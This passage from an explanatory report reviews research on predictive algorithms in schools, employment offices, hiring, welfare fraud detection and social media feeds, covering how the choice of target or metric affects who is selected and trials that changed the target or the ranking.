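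The researchers compared pupils just on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk to find out whether the labels helped. These pupils were nearly identical except for the label, so a jump in graduation at the cut-off would suggest that the high-risk label had led to useful help. The label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6, so it may have helped a lot or not at all.

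One possible reason is that schools didn't know what to do with the scores. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave them no set instructions for acting on a score and didn't systematically record what they did. The system ran until 2023.

Perdomo and colleagues then trained two new models. One used all the data on the pupil, the school and the district, while the other used only facts about the school and district, such as class size and local income. Among the 11% of pupils each model rated most at risk, 61% of the first model's group graduated on time, compared with 68% of the second's. The researchers argue that this difference doesn't matter. If extra help adds 5 percentage points to the chance of graduating for every pupil who isn't already almost certain to graduate, then helping 1,000 pupils from either list produces 50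 more graduates.

Much of the argument depends on that assumption. Of every 1,000 pupils on the first list, 390 would not graduate on time, compared with 320 on the second. If help instead enabled one in eight of those pupils to graduate on time, the first list would yield about 49 extra graduates and the second 40. The Wisconsin data can't establish which assumption is right, because the estimated effect of the label is so uncertain. There is some reason to expect help to work at least as well for pupils on the second list, who attended school more often and had better test scores, and so were closer to graduating.

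The choice also affects who gets help. The first list is 63% male and the second 52.5%. A list based on schools misses struggling pupils in good schools. About 10% of all pupils had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the first model but were not on the second list. These pupils would at least be in schools with more resources and fewer struggling pupils. But a state that targets schools can pay for things that can't be targeted using individual scores, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's at least 500 high schools account for 10% of the pupils who leave without a diploma.

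Wisconsin's schools are highly segregated by income and race, which is why knowing a pupil's school reveals so much about the pupil. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming the same of New York City. Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model, in which aiming help at whole groups works better when inequality between groups is high, budgets are small, data are expensive and individual outcomes are hard to predict.

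### Better predictions or more places

An employment office that wants to help people at risk of long-term unemployment can buy a better model or hire more caseworkers. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, provide a way to compare the two. They measure success as

V = the share of the worst-off β of the population who are among the α that the office can check.

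If the office wants to find the worst-off 20% and has time to interview 20%, both α and β are 0.2. R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains, from 0 for a useless model to 1 for a perfect one. If outcomes and errors both follow bell curves, α, β and R² are enough to calculate V.

For 1,000 jobseekers, of whom 200 are the worst-off, the formula gives these results:

| | Interviews | R² | Worst-off people found |
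|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 0.25 | 87 (44%) |
| Better model | 200 | 0.45 | 109 (54%) |
| More interviews | 400 | 0.25 | 138 (69%) |

The 200 extra interviews find 51 more people, and the better model finds 22 more. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call the ratio of these gains, about 2.4 here, the prediction-access ratio. The office should pay for the interviews unless they cost more than 2.4 times as much as the better model. That cost comparison depends on the time period, because the extra interviews need staff every year, while a better model might be a one-off expense.

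The researchers show mathematically that a small increase in capacity (α) usually achieves more than an equally small increase in the model's explanatory power (R²). This holds when the model is neither very poor nor nearly perfect and the office can't yet check as many people as it wants to find. Improving the model achieves most when the existing one explains almost nothing, or when both the model and the capacity are already close to ideal.

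One study tested a model on German records covering 553,980 spells of unemployment. The model's predictions of how long each spell would last had an R² of only 0.15. About 15% of the spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. An office that checked the 25% of cases with the longest predicted spells would find 56% of the long-term cases, and it would have to check about 40% to find three-quarters of them. A much simpler model, a set of yes-or-no questions that fits on one sheet of paper, found only slightly fewer of the people at risk. In most situations the office could make up the difference by checking a few more people.

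The framework treats checking someone who didn't need it as harmless. That is reasonable for an offer of job training, where the only loss is a caseworker's time. The assumption doesn't suit bail or fraud investigations, where picking more people means jailing or investigating more people who have done nothing wrong. In those cases, this ratio understates how much accuracy matters. V also counts the people the office finds, whether or not it can help them.

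### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues reject much of this kind of prediction. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict a future outcome for individuals and making decisions about them based on the prediction. DEWS fits the definition, but a list of schools ranked by risk does not, because it doesn't single out individuals.

They start with the reasons people give for adopting these systems (accuracy, efficiency and fairness) and then raise seven objections to those reasons. The evidence for the objections is uneven.

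| Objection | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | Supported: DEWS sorted pupils well, but its effect on graduation is uncertain |
| The target differs from what people care about | Strong for the health-care score, weaker for New York bail, where the law asked about missed court dates |
| The training data don't match the place of use | Some support: DEWS had a ranking accuracy of 0.80 in use, compared with 0.86 in an early estimate |
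| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Mixed: the German model explained little, but DEWS did fairly well |
| Changing the algorithm can't fix differences in performance between groups | Doubtful as a general rule: a new label removed most of the measured bias in the health-care score |
| Proper appeals use up the savings | Not tested in the bail, lending, school or unemployment studies |
| People change their behaviour to suit the model | Not tested in those studies either |

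Wang and colleagues argue that these objections recur. They reviewed 387 reports and articles, chose eight particularly consequential systems and found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight. They chose the systems for their importance, so this doesn't show how common the problems are among less prominent ones. They also argue that no redesign can avoid the objections without losing what made prediction attractive. The health-care score is a counterexample to the strongest version of this claim, since the redesigned score was still an automated prediction.

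They conclude that such systems are illegitimate until their developers can justify them. They say critics currently have to prove harm, and that developers should instead have to prove their systems are not harmful.

People also make these decisions badly. Human judgment is inconsistent, expensive and often biased, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' behaviour, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The evidence on mortgage approvals also favours the software. If the New York simulation is even roughly right, having judges decide without an algorithm until its developer has answered every objection would keep many people in jail unnecessarily.

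This reply is strongest where someone has to make a prediction and the only choice is between a person and a model. Bail comes close, because a judge has to decide about each defendant. The reply is much weaker for Wisconsin, where the state could have sent help to its worst-performing schools without scoring any pupils, or for an employment office that could hire more staff. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which simple formulas that people can work out by hand were about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. A model that beats the average judge in a simulation may still fail to improve decisions in a real court, as the Dane County score did. Randomised trials like the one in Dane County are fairer than presuming that either the judge or the score is better, because they hold both to the same standard.

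## Trials of changing what is optimised

If a badly chosen metric causes a harm, a better one should reduce it. This has worked in tests on stored records. Training a health-care score on illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in its top group, and predicting the amount of unpaid tax moved simulated audits towards the rich. But such tests can't show how people will respond to a change, and a new metric can have faults of its own. Researchers and officials have since tried changes in hiring, welfare and social media feeds. Developers can also check for a badly chosen metric before anyone uses the system.

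### Checking a model before use

DWP could use Coston's test on its fraud model. The test could also show whether a law school's admissions score predicts grades better than it predicts an impermissible outcome, such as applicants' sex.

The comparison can use log loss, a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If a model gives a student an 80% chance of passing the bar exam, the penalty is 0.22 if she passes and 1.61 if she fails. Because a score for grades isn't a probability of being male, Coston first recalibrates it separately for each outcome, using data set aside for the purpose. For each person i, the difference is then

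Δᵢ = loss on the impermissible outcome − loss on the intended outcome.

The model passes if this difference is reliably above zero. If there are several acceptable measures of success, the test ranks the losses for each person and checks whether the impermissible outcome tends to have the largest loss.

Coston tried this on data about American law students. A simple model used admissions test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable measures of success were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. When sex was compared with these three measures, it was the worst predicted of the four for 45.7% of students and the best predicted for only 2.4%, so the model passed. When race, recorded only as white or non-white, was compared with them, it was the best predicted for 91% of students, so the model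 did not pass.

Coston also tested a model trained against an adversary, a second model trained to predict each student's race from the first model's internal data. The first model is trained to make that prediction difficult. Its correlation with race was 0.10, compared with 0.39 for the simple model, but it didn't pass the test for race either.

The race result is weaker than it looks, because 93% of the students in the data are white. Predicting a 93% chance of being white for every student produces an average loss of about 0.25, while predicting a 50% chance of above-median grades for every student produces 0.69. Even a score with no information about race could seem to predict race better than it predicts grades, and race could be the best-predicted outcome for nearly every white student. This may be why the second model failed. The simple model's ranking accuracy is better evidence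 against it, because that measure doesn't depend on how common an outcome is. It was 0.89 for race and between 0.63 and 0.76 for the measures of success.

Coston's second example applies the test to COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, using data from Broward County, Florida. The test did not show that COMPAS predicts rearrest better than it predicts whether a defendant is under 25. The result for race was borderline, with a p-value of 0.0255, just above the 0.025 needed to pass. Coston acknowledges that even a pass would not show that rearrest is a good measure of crime.

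The test also depends on someone suspecting the right fault. An auditor who accepted that the health-care score was meant to predict cost could have passed the score, since it predicted cost well. When a model fails even with plenty of data, Coston advises developers to reconsider what they are predicting instead of adjusting the model until it passes.

### When several targets are defensible

Reconsidering the target doesn't always lead to a single right answer. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care about how they choose targets. The data scientists wanted a target that was valid, but also simple, predictable, usable elsewhere and affordable. If a candidate target was too hard to predict, they might swap it for another or combine several. The final choice can therefore depend on how easy an outcome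 is to predict as well as how much it matters.

Combining targets means choosing weights, as Allegheny County did when it gave homelessness half the points in its housing score. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, write the combined score as

score = α₁ŷ₁ + α₂ŷ₂ + … + αₖŷₖ,

where each ŷ is the prediction for one target, on a common scale, and the weights α add up to 1.

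In this invented example, a care programme combines predicted cost and predicted illness.

| Patient | Cost | Illness | Score with all weight on illness | Score with equal weights | Score with all weight on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Q | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| R | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

If the programme has one place, each of the three sets of weights gives it to a different patient. If it has two, R always gets one, and the weights affect only whether P or Q gets the other.

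Watson-Daniels and colleagues tested this on the synthetic hospital records, using total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as targets. They compared the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each target. The share of all costs or illness that these patients accounted for varied by less than 5 percentage points, while the share who were Black varied by more than 10. When the researchers searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients, they got 95% on chronic conditions and 5% on total costs.

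By the researchers' measure, changing the weights could change the decision for nearly 5% of patients, compared with only about 1% to 2% when switching between almost equally accurate models of a single target. But when the programme had room for a tenth of patients, more than half of those selected got a place whatever the weights. Those places are easy to justify, but the rest depend on someone's judgement about how much each target matters.

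Sometimes the only available label is a past human judgement that may be biased. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) kept such a label and changed the model's inputs. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme, treated the admissions officers' scores as correct, then raised men's scores and lowered women's. A model trained on the altered scores could infer sex from the text of the applications almost perfectly, even without a field that recorded it. By the researchers' formula, about 91% of the artificial gap would carry over into the model's predictions, and the measured bias roughly matched that figure.

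The researchers then had a language model score each application on hundreds of criteria set by experts, such as coursework and work experience. Selecting students using predictions based on these scores reduced the disparities between groups and produced a better-qualified class. Because the researchers had added a simple bias themselves, they could measure how well the method removed it. Real prejudice may be harder to remove, especially if it also affects applicants' grades and recommendation letters.

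### Giving unfamiliar applicants a chance

A hiring model can also reject people because its training data included too few people like them. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested a remedy on 88,666 applications for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science at a large American company. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés alone, and only about one interview in ten led to a hire.

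The researchers trained two models on applications from 2016 and 2017 and tested them on those from January 2018 to April 2019. Both models predicted whether the company would hire a person if it interviewed them. The standard model chose the people with the best predicted chances. The exploring model used the formula

score = predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × uncertainty,

where the uncertainty is greater for people whose backgrounds are unusual in the training data.

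Suppose a computer science graduate has a predicted 20% chance of being hired, with an uncertainty of 2 points, and a music graduate has a predicted 15% chance, with an uncertainty of 6 points. The standard model ranks the computer science graduate higher. The exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty, which gives them scores of 23.9 and 26.8, so it selects the music graduate. If the company interviews several music graduates and hires none, their predicted chance falls and their bonus shrinks, so the model stops selecting them.

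The table compares the people whom each method chose for interview.

| | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Asian | 56.8% | 55.5% | 42.6% |
| White | 33.8% | 40.2% | 33.0% |
| Women | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Interviews expected to lead to a hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The exploring model did better than the recruiters on both diversity and hiring. It led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard model, although this difference may be due to chance. Because the number of interviews was fixed, the places gained by Black and Hispanic applicants were mostly lost by Asian applicants, who made up 58% of the pool.

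Part of this shift came from using race as an input. Asian applicants were common in the data, so being Asian lowered an applicant's bonus. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and sex from the exploring model, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, close to their 13% share of the pool. The Asian share rose to 63% and the white share fell to 23%. The expected hiring rate dropped only slightly. This version may also be easier to defend legally, since it doesn't use race directly.

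A quota worked much less well. When the researchers made the standard model's choices match the racial mix of the applicant pool, only about 10% of those choices were likely to lead to a hire, no better than the recruiters' choices. The quota applied to each batch of 100 applicants, so the model had to pick about one Black or Hispanic person from every batch, regardless of how strong the candidates in it were.

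The selective labels problem also applies here, so the researchers estimated the hiring chances of applicants the company never interviewed from those of similar applicants it did interview. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had spotted faults that the data didn't record. But the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the applicants strict recruiters chose to interview were hired no more often than those lenient recruiters chose. The recruiters therefore don't seem to have had much useful information that the models lacked.

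The study did not show that exploring pays off through learning, which is the theoretical argument for it. Neither model visibly learned during the 16-month test. Another limitation is that the target was the company's own hiring decision, which may be biased, and the study had performance ratings for only 180 employees.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried a corrected model on real welfare applicants. The experiment began in 2021 with Smart Check, software that picked out applications for further investigation. Officials believed they could prevent fraud while protecting citizens' rights, according to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The reporters used a public records request to obtain several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants.

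The city took many of the precautions that critics of such systems recommend. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model used 15 data points and an employee checked its results. The entry lists equal treatment among the system's advantages, citing an analysis of bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality. The city also consulted stakeholders and chose a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects the score.

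The first version was nevertheless biased in testing. It unfairly targeted migrants and men, according to Mark's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, which is a futurist's blog post and not a strong source. In response, the city reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others.

Suppose past records mark 30 of every 100 applications from migrants as needing investigation, but only 20 of every 100 from Dutch nationals. If the true rate is 20 for both and staff were simply more suspicious of migrants, a developer can correct for this when training a model by counting each marked migrant application as two-thirds of a case and each unmarked one as eight-sevenths. The migrants' total is then 20 marked and 80 unmarked, the same as for Dutch nationals. But the developer can't tell from the records alone whether this correction is right. If 30 of the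 migrants' applications really needed investigation, the reweighted model will underestimate their risk, and Dutch nationals will face more checks than migrants with the same risk.

The revised model then processed live applications in a pilot. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the investigation reports that some bias remained, including against women. Mark adds that the pilot model unfairly targeted Dutch nationals, so the bias had reversed for both gender and nationality. Overcorrection could explain this, but so could a different mix of applicants or, if the pilot was small, chance. According to MIT Technology Review, the city found the system neither fair nor effective and abandoned it.

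The Amsterdam case is evidence against relying on reweighting, but it is weaker evidence about changing the target, because the city kept the same target and tried to make the model treat different groups more equally. In the American tax simulations, that approach did worse than a new target.

Amsterdam's pilot was valuable because the model had looked acceptable on past data. The city found the new bias during the trial and stopped. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, by contrast, had used its model for benefit advances for about three years before its first known analysis of bias.

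### Reordering social media feeds

Researchers can change a feed without the platform's help by asking users to install a browser extension that reorders posts before they appear. Piccardi and colleagues did this on X for ten days, moving hostile posts up or down people's feeds. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving these posts down narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale.

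Stray and colleagues tested whether other rankings would work too, on other platforms and for longer. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to keep their normal feeds or use one of five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election. The table gives each ranking's effect on an index of polarisation, which combined feelings about the two parties and comfort with having friends in each.

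| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging | Moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Bridging with less toxicity | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
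| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Added news | Inserted stories from 95 credible and politically varied outlets | −0.044 |

Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 points, so someone who rated their own side 75 and the other 25 might move from a gap of 50 to one of 48.5. The change is small, but the average gap among Americans has been growing by about 0.6 points a year, so it would reverse about two and a half years of growth. People felt warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own.

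The result could still be a fluke. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and the effect on polarisation was significant only at the 5% level. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were unrelated, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten would reach that level. But all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and the effect was close in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found, which both favour a real effect. The experiment found no effect on well-being, support for political violence or empathy with the other side. Even the ranking that added news didn't improve people's knowledge of the news.

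Time spent fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking isn't necessarily the best for its business. However, the extension worked only on computers, so it could have missed a drop in time spent on X on phones.

Users rated their experiences 0.038 standard deviations worse on questions such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something that affected them badly. The decline came mainly from the rankings that added news (−0.068) and challenged stereotypes (−0.064). Bad news can be upsetting, and these rankings may also have displaced posts that people valued. The bridging ranking with less toxicity reduced polarisation almost as much as adding news did, without a significant decline in experiences, so it looks like the better compromise. Jigsaw, the Google unit that built the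 classifiers for both bridging rankings, partly funded the tests of those rankings.

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and answered a survey, and only 3,739 completed the final survey. The researchers found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others, so the dropout probably didn't distort the comparison. But the people who stayed may be unusually willing to tolerate an altered feed.

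Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking, because it would reach phones and encourage people to write different posts. They cite a review of other attempts to reduce polarisation, and these attempts, mostly single sessions, shifted feelings by 5.4 points on average. A ranking has a smaller effect but can run indefinitely for every user. Writers might learn to imitate the posts it favours, so a bridging score could become another measure that people game.

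### Who pays for the change and who chooses it

When places are limited, any new ranking that gives one person a place takes it from someone else. To judge whether a change did more than move the harm, researchers need a measure of success other than who gets selected. In the hiring study, Asian applicants lost interviews, but the expected hiring rate was well above the recruiters'. In Amsterdam, the system wasn't effective, so there was no benefit to weigh against the new bias. In the feed experiment, adding news seems to have reduced hostility between parties while giving users a slightly worse experience.

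Operators are more likely to adopt a change if they lose little by it, as the hospital would have by predicting illness. A company may not want to give up even a few likely hires for the sake of diversity, though it might accept the exploring model as a replacement for recruiters. A loss of 22 seconds a day per person is small, but it is large across all of Facebook's users, and the company may not accept it unless a court or regulator requires its competitors to accept it too. Part of Meta's settlement with the American states also depends on its rivals.

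The people affected had little say in any of these objectives. Economists chose the hiring bonus, officials chose Amsterdam's goals, and academic judges and organisers selected the new feeds. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that designing a feed to change people's attitudes raises ethical and political questions. Participants in the feed study had at least agreed to join and could remove the extension.

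Watson-Daniels and colleagues' method can serve opposite purposes, because it can find the weights that give a group the most places or the fewest. It can also identify the patients whose selection depends on the weights, so a hospital could have a doctor review those cases individually.
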